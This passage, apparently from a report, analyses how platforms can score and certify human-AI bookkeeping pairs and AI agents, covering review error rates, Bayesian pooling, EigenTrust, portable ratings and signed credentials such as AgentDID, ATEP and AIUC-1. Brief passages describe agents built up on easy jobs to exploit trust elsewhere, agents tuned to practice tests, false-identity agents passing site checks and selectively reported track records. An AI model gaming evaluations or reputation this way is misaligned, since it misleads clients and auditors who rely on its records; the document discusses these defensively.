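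Both averages compare the pair with the better of the person and the AI working alone, so neither shows that people and AI shouldn't work together. A client often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better. A pair may also do better than the bookkeeper alone but worse than the agent alone, which is still an improvement for a client who was going to hire the bookkeeper anyway.

How the two divide the work also matters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared panels of three reviewers for scientific papers. Panels of two people and one AI made about 3.9 useful comments per paper that no one else on the panel had made, as many as panels of three people, and they made fewer flawed comments. The number fell to 3.5 with one person and two AIs, a drop that could be chance, and fell sharply with no people. Reviewers on these panels add their own comments and don't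 rewrite each other's, so they have less opportunity to spoil another's work than a bookkeeper who edits a draft.

The order of work may matter too. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) simulated a person and an AI making a series of linked decisions. The pair did best when a capable person went first and the AI followed, because the simulated AI consistently built on whatever it received, including a bad start. These results largely follow from how the model represents people and AI, so they are a reason to test the order rather than evidence about real pairs. A platform can prepare for such a test by recording whether the bookkeeper or the agent wrote the first draft.

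### When a reviewer lowers quality

Review does harm when the reviewer spoils more accounts than he repairs, that is, when (1 − d)s is greater than dc. The bookkeeper in the earlier table catches 80 percent of errors and spoils 1.25 percent of correct drafts. With a draft error rate of 20 percent, he is clearly worth having. If the agent improves until that rate is below about 1.5 percent, he does more harm than good, even though his own work hasn't changed, because there are so few errors left to catch. This would fit the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI together do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better party, although their average doesn't show that this is the cause.

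The bookkeeper may also change. After fifty correct drafts in a row, he may understandably start to over-rely on the agent, accepting its work without checking it well enough to notice errors. Suppose the agent's draft error rate falls from 50 to 10 percent, while the bookkeeper's catch rate falls from 90 to 50 percent. The pair fails on 5 percent of accounts both before and after. The joint record alone would not show that the agent had become much better or that the bookkeeper was now missing half the errors. Something similar could have happened at the software company described earlier, where, according to He and colleagues, reviewers commented on far fewer changes while the share of reverted changes barely moved. Without the catch rates, nobody can tell whether those reviewers had become careless or had less to correct.

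A record that credits the pair will still make a reviewer look good even when he makes the results worse. Suppose an agent alone would succeed 98 percent of the time, a bookkeeper alone 70 percent, and the two together 95 percent. The bookkeeper's Shapley share is the average of what he would add with no agent (0.70) and what he adds to the agent's work (−0.03), or 0.335. He gets about a third of the credit for results that would have been better without him. That may be a fair way to split a bonus, but a client deciding whether to pay for him needs to know that he lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points. She might still keep him if she wants a named person to answer for her accounts.

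To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as 98 percent versus 95 percent, the platform would need about 590 accounts from the agent alone and another 590 from the pair. If the platform had saved the agent's drafts, it could compare the draft and final version of each account. It would then need only about 430 accounts, assuming the bookkeeper repaired and spoiled them at the rates in the 98 percent example.

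## Pooling records across pairs, versions and raters

Few pairs will ever close the hundreds of accounts that such comparisons need, and the agent may get a new model long before they reach that number. A platform can also use evidence from similar pairs, from the agent's earlier versions or from other sites. This evidence is less relevant than the pair's own recent jobs, so the platform has to decide how much weight to give it.

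### New pairs

Suppose a new pair has closed five accounts, all without a correction. Its success rate is 100 percent, but five accounts are too few to trust that figure. The beta estimate with a uniform prior gives 6/7, or 86 percent, which is probably too low if most pairs on the platform do well. If the success rates of past pairs follow a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2, the platform can start the new pair with 18 imaginary successes and 2 imaginary failures. The pair's estimated success rate is then 23/25, or 92 percent.

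Statisticians call this partial pooling. The result lies between the pair's own 100 percent and the group's average of 90 percent, and it is closer to the average because the prior counts as 20 jobs and the pair has only five. The prior matters less as the record grows. The bookkeeper and his agent, with 190 successes in 200 jobs, would get 208/220, or 94.5 percent, compared with 95 percent without the prior.

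The platform can estimate the prior from past results. Suppose several hundred pairs have each closed 50 accounts, with an average success rate of 90 percent and a variance of 0.0060 between pairs. Luck alone would produce a variance of about 0.0017 over 50 jobs, so about 0.0043 reflects real differences in quality. A beta distribution with mean m and parameters a and b has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Setting this equal to 0.0043 gives a + b of about 20, so a mean of 90 percent makes a about 18 and b about 2. If the standard deviation in quality between pairs were twice as large, the prior would count as only about four jobs, and a pair with five successes in five jobs would have an estimated success rate of 95 percent.

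When both partners in a new pair have worked with others, the platform can centre the prior on the success rate those records predict for the pair instead of on the general average. In the earlier example of rotating partners, the predicted rate for a colleague and a second agent was 81 percent. If the prior again counts as 20 jobs, nine successes in the pair's first ten jobs raise the estimate only to 84 percent, but 180 in 200 raise it to 89 percent. The platform therefore needs a long joint record before it concludes that the two work unusually well together.

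Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it is unfair to excellent pairs and to the next clients of poor ones. An excellent pair would need 80 successes in a row to reach an estimated success rate of 98 percent. A pair that fails on four of its first ten accounts would still have an estimate of 80 percent.

The choice of group can also be unfair. If a platform pooled bookkeepers by nationality, each newcomer would start with a score that partly reflected the failures of others from the same country. Even a neutral grouping can hurt people who have trouble getting hired. *The duality of reputation portability* (Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner, 2024) cites studies finding that clients on labour platforms were less likely to hire foreigners, people of colour and workers from developing countries. Workers who get fewer jobs take longer to build a record that outweighs the prior,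 so the good ones among them look average for longer.

There is evidence from a real labour market that pooling helps. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, predicted workers' performance in a given category of work from their own ratings and those of workers with similar histories. On more than a million tasks from oDesk, a predecessor of Upwork, their models were up to 25 percent more accurate than predictions based on feedback alone. Some of the models also allowed a worker's quality to change over time. But all of them learned from clients' ratings, so they may predict client satisfaction better than they predict whether the work is correct.

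### After a model update

Suppose the agent gets a new model after the pair has closed 200 accounts, 190 of them correctly, and the pair then closes eight of the next ten correctly. The old results are still relevant because the bookkeeper, the instructions and the tools are the same, but they also depend on the old model. The platform can count each old account as a fraction w of a new one. With a uniform prior, the estimated probability that the pair closes the next account correctly is (1 + 190w + 8)/(2 + 200w + 10).

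| Weight on each old job | Old record counts as | Estimated success rate | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 jobs | 93.9% | 3% to 10% |
| 0.1 | 20 jobs | 87.5% | 4% to 26% |
| 0 | 0 jobs | 75.0% | 6% to 52% |

The ten new accounts are too few to show which row is right. A pair that still succeeded 95 percent of the time would have about a 9 percent chance of failing on two or more of them, so the failures are a reason for concern but don't prove that the new model is worse.

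Unlike a forgetting factor, this method discounts the old jobs only once, at the update. It shrinks successes and failures by the same proportion, so the old success rate stays at 95 percent but has less evidence behind it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, similarly keeps an agent's score the same during inactivity but reduces the evidence behind it.

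Regression tests could help to set the fraction. These are a fixed set of tasks that an operator runs on every new version to check that nothing has got worse. For an agent's own record, the platform could run each version on the same few hundred practice accounts and measure how much the success rate typically changes from one version to the next. Call the standard deviation of these changes τ, after removing the part due to luck. If the old record has n jobs and a success rate of p, it is worth about

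p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)/n + τ²]

jobs after an update. With a success rate of 95 percent and a typical change of 5 percentage points, 200 old jobs are worth about 17, which is close to the one-tenth weight in the table. With a typical change of 1 point, they are worth about 140.

A longer record of the old version hardly helps when updates are disruptive. At a typical change of 5 points, even 2,000 old jobs are worth only about 19 new ones. A platform should therefore cap the number of new jobs an old record can count as. If it instead counted every old job as one-tenth of a new one, those 2,000 jobs would count as 200, and the new version could fail many times before its score fell much.

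The tests measure the agent alone, but a change in its error rate has a smaller effect on the pair's failure rate because the bookkeeper catches some of the errors. If he catches 80 percent of them, a 5-point rise in the draft error rate adds 1 point to the pair's failure rate, so the pair's old record deserves more weight than the agent's. This assumes that he catches the new model's errors as easily as the old one's. Two versions can each pass 95 of 100 practice accounts but fail on different ones, and he may be used to looking for the old mistakes. The platform should compare results account by account as well as in total.

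If the new version does clearly worse on the tests, the platform should also lower the old success rate before counting it. Counting a smaller fraction of the old record would only weaken the evidence for 95 percent, when the tests have shown that 95 percent is too high. The platform should keep some of the practice accounts secret, or operators may tune their agents to them.

### Weighing raters

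A record usually combines verdicts from many people, and some notice more faults than others. Suppose 90 percent of accounts are correct, and a café owner gives five stars to 95 percent of the correct ones and 90 percent of the faulty ones. Her five stars raise the chance that an account is correct from 90 percent to only 90.5 percent. A pass from a second accountant, who passes 98 percent of correct accounts and 20 percent of faulty ones, raises it from 90 percent to about 98 percent.

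The platform can estimate these rates from jobs where it later learned the truth, if it stored every verdict separately, as in the entry for account 137. Chishti and colleagues point out that expert reviewers may disagree and automated tools raise false alarms, so a reputation system should track how reliable each verifier has been.

On a new platform, nobody may know which raters are reliable. One solution is to give more weight to raters who have good ratings. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied this to file-sharing networks, where some users answered requests with fake files. Suppose three bookkeeping firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, pass work to one another and rate the results.

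1. For each of the other firms, a rater subtracts its bad experiences from its good ones and sets negative totals to zero. Cedar has had one good job from Birch and four bad ones, a total of −3, so Birch gets zero from Cedar.

2. The platform divides each rater's totals by their sum, so that every firm hands out shares that add up to 1. Ash has a total of 30 for Birch and 10 for Cedar, which become 0.75 and 0.25. Without this step, a firm could raise its friends' scores simply by reporting huge totals.

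| Rater | Share to Ash | Share to Birch | Share to Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Birch | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Cedar | 1.00 | 0 | – |

3. The platform chooses one or more parties to trust in advance, known as pre-trusted parties, and gives them all the trust at the start. If it chooses Ash, the scores begin at 1 for Ash and 0 for the others.

4. In each round, every firm passes on its current score according to its shares. The platform reduces these amounts by a fixed fraction, here 20 percent, and gives that part back to the pre-trusted parties. After one round, Birch has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, Cedar has 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and Ash has the 0.20 that went back to it. After two rounds, Ash has 0.60, Birch 0.12 and Cedar 0.28.

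5. The platform repeats this until the scores stop changing. In matrix notation, the new scores are (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, where C is the table of shares, t the current scores, a the fraction given back, and p the distribution of trust among the pre-trusted parties. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

The final scores depend heavily on which firm the platform trusts in advance.

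| Pre-trusted firm | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Ash | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Birch | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Cedar | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The ratings are the same in every row, but Birch ranks first if the platform trusts Birch and last if it trusts Cedar. Rankings in larger networks with many pre-trusted parties would depend less on any one of them. But someone still has to judge which parties to pre-trust, because that can't be determined from the ratings.

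Kamvar and colleagues consider the pre-trusted parties essential, because a group whose members rate only each other would otherwise keep any trust that reached it. None of the pre-trusted parties may belong to such a group. (A later section covers these groups and the fake identities that often fill them.) Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing the network's designers or first few users, who have little reason to destroy it, and leave other ways of choosing to future research. A bookkeeping platform could choose accountants who audit other people's work and don't compete for jobs themselves.

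In their simulations, only about 10 percent of downloads were fake even when as many as 70 percent of users always served fake files. Most of those fake downloads came from honest users who shared bad files by mistake. But the method assumes that users who provide good files also give honest ratings. A bookkeeper may do excellent work and still judge other people's work carelessly, and a wrong depreciation charge is much harder to recognise than a fake file. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) also notes that in some systems, misleading endorsements may have no serious consequences for whoever gave them.

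The scores are shares of a fixed total, so Ash's 0.49 is not a success rate, and all three firms could be excellent or mediocre. Cedar's bad experience with Birch counts the same as no experience. Dividing by the sum also discards information about how much evidence there was, so Birch's shares would be the same after ten jobs or a thousand. A client therefore needs each firm's own record of successes and failures too. *Deliberative Curation* combines the two methods, with an adjustable weight between an agent's own beta estimate and its EigenTrust score.

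The top-ranked party may also get all the work. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, when users always downloaded from the highest-scoring user available, one user ended up serving almost everyone, and it was a different user in each run. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores, with a 10 percent chance reserved for users with a score of zero, worked better. It spread the work and let newcomers earn a reputation, without letting through more fake files. A bookkeeping platform could likewise reserve some low-stakes jobs for new pairs.

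### Records from other platforms

If the pair moves to a new marketplace, the operator will want to bring the record of the 200 accounts. The new marketplace has to know what the work included and what the ratings meant. "Monthly close" may include payroll on only one of the sites, and four stars may be a good score on one and a bad score on the other.

Even an identical scale does not guarantee comparable scores. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers matched more than 2,000 properties listed on both Airbnb and TripAdvisor in 2015. Both sites use five stars, and the properties' average ratings were close, at 4.7 and 4.6. But ratings on one site explained little of the variation on the other. When the researchers ranked the properties within each of four cities, the correlation between the two sites' rankings ranged from 0.05 in San Diego to 0.33 in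 Los Angeles (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlations rose slightly in the later data.

These were the same buildings, so the disagreement must come largely from the guests, the sites' rules or chance. Some of it probably comes from the scale, because both sites rounded ratings to the nearest half-star and most properties had 4.5 or 5. The study compares ratings and can't show whether a host behaves equally well towards guests from both sites. (A later section reports that agents' scores on different blockchains are not correlated either.)

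Clients pay attention to imported ratings. Tran Nhat and colleagues asked 239 people to choose among four workers, some of whom had ratings from another platform. Having more imported ratings increased demand for a worker, but only about 35 percent as much as having the same number of local ones. If that ratio holds for large numbers, 2,000 imported ratings count as much as 700 local ones, and a worker who arrives with them immediately overtakes a local worker with 100. The researchers warn that portable ratings could therefore concentrate work among people who are already successful.

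They also review studies of which ratings people accept. In one, good ratings from eBay could reduce trust in an Uber driver. In another, imported ratings increased trust only if they came from the same type of job and the worker had no local ratings. This is sensible, because outside evidence matters most when there is no other evidence. But the 35 percent figure describes how clients behave, and the right weight might be higher or lower. A platform could estimate the right weight by testing how well old results predict new ones for workers active on both sites.

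Records would be easier to compare if platforms exchanged individual entries instead of scores, but the entries contain clients' private business. Even without a name, a café with 212 transactions and a new oven in June may be easy to identify. Chishti and colleagues note the same difficulty with private software, where outside verifiers may not be able to see the code. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes that agents which link parts of a network exchange short summaries of reputation instead of full histories. Summaries are safer for clients, but the receiving platform can't check them or sort the jobs into its own categories, so it could reasonably give them less weight. In *TrustFlow*, a method for spreading reputation through a network of agents, Seliuchenko (2026) counts an interaction with hidden content as 0.3 of an ordinary one, although this figure is a setting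 in his experiments rather than a measurement.

### Who keeps the joint record

The bookkeeper may want to leave the platform and take the 200 accounts with him. The European Union's directive on platform work gives people who work through digital labour platforms a right to take their personal data elsewhere, including ratings and reviews. The platform must provide free tools for this and, if the worker asks, send the data directly to a third party. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. For platform workers, the directive removes a doubt about whether ratings are portable. Tran Nhat and colleagues had cited the view that the older data-protection right to portability did not cover ratings, because they come from the reviewers rather than the worker.

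The right belongs to the person, so the company that operates the agent can't use it, and using it must not harm clients' own data-protection rights. The article that creates the right doesn't address ratings that a worker earned together with an AI agent, which describe the operator's product as much as his work. A bookkeeper employed by an ordinary accountancy firm doesn't work through a platform, so he will depend on his contract when he leaves.

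Unlike a client list, a record keeps most of its value when both parties have a copy. The bookkeeper and the operator could both truthfully say that they closed 200 accounts together and that 190 needed no correction. But either might present the result as his alone. A shared record should therefore name both parties and the agent's version, and neither party should be able to delete the other's name.

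If the platform kept the drafts and had them audited, the bookkeeper can also take the counts of errors he caught and drafts he spoiled, and the agent can take the count of errors in its drafts. These counts contain no information about clients. They would help a firm that wants to hire the bookkeeper without the agent, though his catch rate may change when he reviews a different agent's mistakes.

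The same division helps if the bookkeeper stays but the agent's licence ends. The joint record then describes a pair that no one can hire any more, but his own counts and those of the replacement agent can supply the prior for the new pair. Without the drafts, the platform would have to guess how much of the 95 percent was due to him. Before the first job, the contract should settle who may copy the joint record and whether the drafts will still be available, since a party leaving on bad terms will have little reason to agree afterwards.

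### One score or several

A platform that pools all its records gives each agent one score. This is simple and uses all the evidence, but success at easy work can hide failure at hard work. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* warns that a malicious agent could build a reputation on easy topics and exploit it in another field. It therefore runs a version of EigenTrust separately for each topic, and adjusts which agents it trusts in advance based on how they have behaved elsewhere.

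Seliuchenko replaces the single score with a long list of numbers showing which subjects an agent's reputation comes from. A client describes her task in ordinary words, and the system looks for agents whose reputation matches the description. In a test with 50 agents in eight fields, up to 98 percent of the top five suggestions were relevant when the agents had many dealings with each other, and 78 percent when they had few. Seliuchenko works for Robutler, a company in this field, and the test measured whether the system found agents with the right expertise, not whether they did the job well.

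*AgentReputation* gives each agent a separate reputation card for each type of task, with more weight on recent jobs and on those that passed stricter checks. An agent entering a new field would start with almost no record. The paper suggests that such an agent could put down a larger deposit, accept restricted jobs or complete demonstration tasks, but leaves the best combination to future experiments.

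Forethought makes a similar case for public figures in its design for reliability tracking. Software would collect someone's past statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI model would then check the claims against primary sources and assess whether the predictions came true and whether the person kept the promises. A reader could learn that a company's chief executive is reliable about sales but regularly gives release dates that are too early. Forethought argues that a general reputation mixes these together and is easier to game. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

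Forethought also expects people to respond by making only dull, safe statements or by deleting old ones that turned out badly, and suggests tracking who does this. Agents' operators could do much the same by declining hard jobs or closing a card with a poor score. Clients should be able to see which jobs an operator declined and which cards it closed.

Strict separation wastes evidence, however. Suppose the bookkeeper and his agent have done only four payroll accounts and got three right, so their payroll card shows 75 percent. If pairs' success rates usually differ little between types of work, the platform could start the card with 19 successes and 1 failure, in line with their overall 95 percent, and estimate 22/24, or 92 percent. The results of Kokkodis and Ipeirotis suggest that some borrowing helps, since their models did better than simple feedback scores while still predicting each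 category of work separately. But where a single failure would be ruinous, as in the security audit of software that controls 10 million dollars, Chishti and colleagues have good reason to ignore unrelated jobs, because an attacker could collect hundreds of easy successes to get one such job.

Evidence of dishonesty should carry over to other kinds of work more readily than evidence of skill. An agent that is poor at payroll may be excellent at bank reconciliation, but an operator that forged a client's bank statement could do the same on any job. The platform should therefore show the forgery on all of the operator's cards.

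## Signed credentials and who issues them

The bookkeeper and the operator can each take a copy of their joint record to a new marketplace, but clients there have no reason to trust a file that either of them could have edited. If the old platform signs the record, those clients can at least check who produced it and whether anyone has changed it since.

### The life of a credential

Suppose the pair asks the platform for a credential stating that they closed 200 accounts and that 190 needed no later correction.

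1. The issuer examines the evidence. The platform checks that the request comes from the pair, then counts the verdicts in its own records. A careful issuer might also pay an accountant to recheck a few of the accounts.

2. The issuer signs the claim. It adds its own identifier, the pair's, and an expiry date, and signs the whole document with its private key.

3. The holder presents the credential. The holder signs it together with a random number from the new client's software, as in the key check described earlier, so someone who has only copied the credential can't present it.

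4. The relying party checks it. Her software tests both signatures and confirms that the credential describes the party presenting it. It then makes sure that the credential hasn't expired and that the issuer hasn't revoked it, usually by looking it up in a list that the issuer publishes. Finally, she decides whether she accepts this issuer.

Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* covers a proposal by Indicio for machine-readable lists of trusted issuers, which an agent could consult when it deals with an unfamiliar party. Somebody still has to decide which issuers belong on the list, but software can do the rest. Credential checks protect only the businesses that run them. In tests by the security company DataDome, about 80 percent of sites let through agents with a false identity.

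If every check succeeds, the client knows that someone with the platform's private key signed this statement and that nobody has altered it since. She still can't tell whether the count is right or whether the agent still runs the model that did the work. To judge that, she needs to know what the issuer examined, which might be the agent's test results, its past work, or its operator's procedures.

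### Test results

In AgentDID, described by Xu and colleagues, the issuer tests the agent itself. The issuer gets a signed statement from the agent's controller that the agent belongs to the controller. To confirm which model the agent uses, the issuer sends a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer can build into a model's text. It then tries out each tool the agent claims to have and runs standard benchmarks. The example credential gives a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents, along with the benchmark's version and a link to the full report, where the client can see which tasks the score covers. This matters because an agent that is good at planning household chores and shopping online may still make bookkeeping errors, such as recording a new oven as a repair.

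Xu and colleagues argue that attackers have almost no chance of forging these credentials, but this assumes that issuers do their job properly. They report that registering an identifier costs 88 cents and that one agent takes about 13.5 seconds to check another. The issuer in their prototype only fills in a template and signs it, so these figures leave out the examination, which is probably the expensive part. They describe a check for expiry but none for revocation, so an issuer that discovered a faulty test would have to wait for the credential to expire.

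*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of agents, called NANDA, that would let each client choose which issuers to trust. Each entry leads to a document called AgentFacts, which lists the agent's abilities, addresses and evaluations. AgentFacts needs an issuer's signature, whereas an operator can write whatever it likes on an A2A agent card. Companies, industries or regions could each run a "trust zone" with its own rules for issuing and revoking credentials, and zones could recognise one another's credentials. A client could accept only issuers on their own list or require two independent audits.

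Separate zones make sense because people who can judge a bookkeeping agent can rarely judge a medical one. But when zones recognise each other, a client who trusts one zone may end up relying on the most careless issuer in another. An issuer can also have a stake in the result. In Raskar and colleagues' example, Salesforce provides a translation agent and also issues its "verified" certificate. The agent's performance score lists a separate auditor, but the certificate shows only that Salesforce vouches for its own product.

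### Past work

*ATEP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a "passport" that a marketplace computes from its own log of an agent's jobs, or sessions. Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, the issuing marketplace in the proposal's examples. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that one person has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is not an adopted standard, and it expires on 8 March 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

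The passport lists successes and failures, the websites where the agent has worked, and a trust tier.

| Tier | Minimum sessions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 0 | None |
| Basic | 10 | None |
| Verified | 50 | The agent has its own cryptographic key |
| Trusted | 200 | Key, and a manual review by the platform |

The success rate doesn't affect the tier. An agent that failed all its first 50 jobs would become Verified if it had a key. Tiers never fall automatically, although an administrator can lower one. Stone's reason is that operators might otherwise delete failed sessions, but the same draft forbids deleting anything from the log.

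The success rate does count towards badges, which expire after 90 days unless the agent still qualifies. But the rate covers the agent's whole history, so an agent with 1,940 successes in 2,000 jobs could fail its next 40 and keep a badge that requires a 95 percent success rate. The passport also has no field for the model, so an agent that switched to a new model would keep its tier and badges.

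Stone writes that nobody can inflate the passport by hand, because the log only allows additions. But clients at another marketplace see only the signed totals. The first marketplace keeps the log and calculates and signs the totals, and it benefits if its agents look good. Stone sensibly suggests that the second marketplace treat the figures as advisory and perhaps require five local jobs before it honours the tier.

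In an earlier draft, which expired in September 2026, Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, gives a formula that turns the last 90 days of work into a score out of 1,000:

score = 400 × r₁ × min(1, n₁/100) + 600 × r₂ × min(1, n₂/50)

Here r₁ is the share of n₁ browser tasks that succeeded, and r₂ is the share of n₂ paid transactions that settled. The formula rounds each part down. Agents with enough jobs reach the Standard tier at 700 points and the Elite tier at 850.

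The formula underrates agents with small records because it treats jobs they haven't done yet much like failures. An agent that fails on 15 percent of 200 tasks and 15 percent of 100 transactions scores 850 and is Elite. An agent that succeeds on all of its 60 tasks and 30 transactions scores 600 and gets no tier, although the beta method from earlier would put its success rate at about 99 percent.

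The draft's example shows that a signed certificate can contain a wrong score. An agent with 76 successes in 80 tasks and 38 in 40 transactions should score 304 + 456 = 760, but the printed certificate gives 759. It lists the second part as 455 in one place and 456 in another, probably because of rounding. A one-point error hardly matters, but checking the signature wouldn't reveal a 200-point error either.

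SwarmScore's signatures also use a shared secret key, so anyone who can check a certificate can forge one. By April 2026, Stone had changed the passport to public-key signatures, which a client can check but not forge.

### The operator's procedures

An operator's procedures include how it tests updates, limits what the agent can access, and responds to errors. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, compares several frameworks for such procedures. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Accredited bodies certify organisations that meet it, but they don't certify the behaviour of a particular agent under this standard. Two frameworks from NIST, the American standards agency, offer guidance on managing AI risk. Zeltser says the main one, the AI Risk Management Framework, has no direct route to certification.

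In September 2026, the American financial-crime agency FinCEN and four other regulators said banks may accept verifiable credentials when they check customers' identities, according to Biometric Update. These credentials help a bank establish whom an agent represents, but not how well the agent works.

AIUC-1 combines tests of a specific agent with an audit of the controls around it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the scheme in 2025. Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to carry out the audits, describes four steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's controls, helps close them, and tests the agent for problems such as false answers, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. An auditor then reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

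Sensiba, another auditing firm, says that auditors must examine production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. For the scheme, the standards body BSI audits the applicant's policies and processes. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months.

The company that wants a certificate normally pays for it. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for assessments under the European Union's AI Act, which BSI did not yet have the official designation to carry out. Applicants pay a fee in advance and don't get it back if they fail, so BSI wouldn't lose this fee by rejecting someone, although it might lose later business.

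| Scheme | What it certifies | Evidence | Who pays the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDID (prototype) | Test performance | Watermark check, tool tests, benchmarks | Not specified |
| ATEP (draft) | Past work | The marketplace's log | No fee specified |
| ISO 42001 | The operator's management of AI | Policies, governance and management processes | Normally the operator |
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | Code, logs, policies and hostile tests | The operator |

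### A credential for a pair

None of these schemes issues a credential for one particular person working with one particular agent. SwarmScore comes closest, because its definition of an agent can include a "human-in-the-loop", but its certificate doesn't record what the human does. The following proposal describes what a platform could certify about the bookkeeper and his agent.

| Field | Example |
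|---|---|
| Subjects | The bookkeeper's professional licence; the agent's key; the operator's registered name |
| Division of work | The agent drafts every entry; the bookkeeper reviews the draft and may change anything |
| Version | Dated name of the model; version of the instructions; list of tools |
| Task scope | Monthly accounts for cafés with up to 300 transactions, one currency and no payroll |
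| Review procedure | The bookkeeper checks every entry before delivery and reviews no more than five accounts a day |
| Results | 190 of 200 accounts without later correction; an audit found 40 wrong drafts, of which he fixed 32, and 2 correct drafts that he spoiled |
| Events that end it | A new model or new instructions; either party leaves; he exceeds five accounts a day or loses his licence; otherwise, six months after issue |

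If the agent's version changed during the 200 jobs, the credential should give the results for each version separately. The limit is five accounts a day because the results may not hold if the operator assigns fifty.

The W3C data model allows a credential to describe more than one subject, so this wouldn't need a new format. Both parties should have to sign the client's random number when they present the credential. If the agent's signature were enough, the operator could dismiss the bookkeeper and keep showing clients the results he helped produce. Even two signatures don't prove that he will do the review, so the client's contract should require him to.

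The conditions that end the credential are the hardest to enforce. The platform can count the accounts the bookkeeper reviews and see when he stops signing them off. But it may not notice that the operator has switched to a cheaper model, and the operator has little reason to report it. A short validity period limits how long the credential can mislead clients after an unreported change.

Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal only the fields of a signed credential that a client needs. In one common method, the issuer adds a secret random value to each field, computes a hash of the two together, and signs the list of hashes. The holder reveals a field and its random value, and the client checks that they produce a hash on the signed list. A holder can also prove that a hidden number meets a condition. In Biometric Update's example, a buyer's agent proves that its spending limit covers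 a purchase without revealing the limit. Raskar and colleagues leave proofs of this kind for future work.

The pair could misuse this by revealing the 190 successes and hiding the 10 failures. The issuer should therefore put both numbers in a single field, with the task scope and the agent's version.

### Results the holder doesn't show

A holder can hide a whole credential even if it can't hide part of one. Suppose an operator pays for the same 100-task test five times, and its agent succeeds on 80 percent of such tasks in the long run. The best of the five scores will average about 85 percent because of luck. If the operator shows clients only that score, the agent will look better than it is, even though the signature is valid and the score is accurate.

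The forecasting benchmark Foresight Arena is designed to stop agents from choosing their results afterwards. Each agent combines its forecasts with a secret random value and posts a hash of them to a public blockchain before the deadline. After the deadline, it publishes the forecasts and the random value, and a program checks that they produce the same hash. The agent can't change its forecasts after posting the hash, and its rivals can't copy them before the deadline. The outcomes come from the prediction market's own settlement system, so the organisers can't choose them.

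Operators can still report the resulting track record selectively, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that nobody can. Anyone can enter under a new address, and they describe no penalty for an agent that posts a hash and never reveals its forecasts. If an operator entered 20 agents with no skill, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed a test of skill at the 5 percent significance level. The operator could then advertise that agent and abandon the others. The paper's results come from a simulation, so it isn't known whether real entrants behave this way. Counting unrevealed forecasts as wrong would stop agents from benefiting by hiding bad ones, and listing all of an operator's agents together would help reveal the abandoned ones.

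The bookkeeping platform could protect its drafts the same way. If it published a hash of each draft before the bookkeeper opened it, nobody could later substitute a better draft to make the agent look more accurate.

Clients of an ordinary test laboratory instead need to ask it for every test it has started on that agent, including those the operator abandoned. Stone suggests a similar check for passports, because an agent might present an old one from before a bad month. The relying party should look for an update within the last 24 hours and can ask the marketplace for the current figures.

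### Issuers that compete on leniency

An operator that pays for its own audit can look for an auditor who will pass it easily. Zeltser notes that applicants for AIUC-1 certification choose their auditor, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged SOC 2, an older certification for companies that handle customers' data. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so applicants largely decide what the audit covers.

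AIUC has several roles that could conflict. It writes the standard, authorises the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps applicants fix problems before it tests them. Schellman says its own role is only to assess, not to advise, but it depends on AIUC for authorisation. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

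AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This gives AIUC a good incentive to certify carefully, as long as it bears those losses itself. A company that only earned commission on another insurer's policies would have a much weaker incentive. Insurance also does little about small errors, such as a misfiled oven, because hardly any client will make a claim over them.

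The two independent audits that Raskar and colleagues suggest would help only if the operator can't choose the auditors freely. Suppose a bad agent has a 50 percent chance of passing any one audit, and the auditors' mistakes are independent. Its chance of passing two assigned audits is 25 percent. But if the operator can try ten auditors and hide the failures, the chance that at least two will pass the agent is about 99 percent. The platform should therefore assign the auditors and record every attempt. It could also publish how often each auditor's approved agents later fail, so that clients could stop accepting audits from lenient auditors.

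### Results that go out of date

Quarterly tests are frequent for a certification, but models can change faster. An agent that called its model by the general name "deepseek-chat" could have passed a test in January and been running a different model by March. Zeltser advises clients to find out which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The standard also changes. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision that added controls for voice agents, so a certificate should also include the version of the standard it applies.

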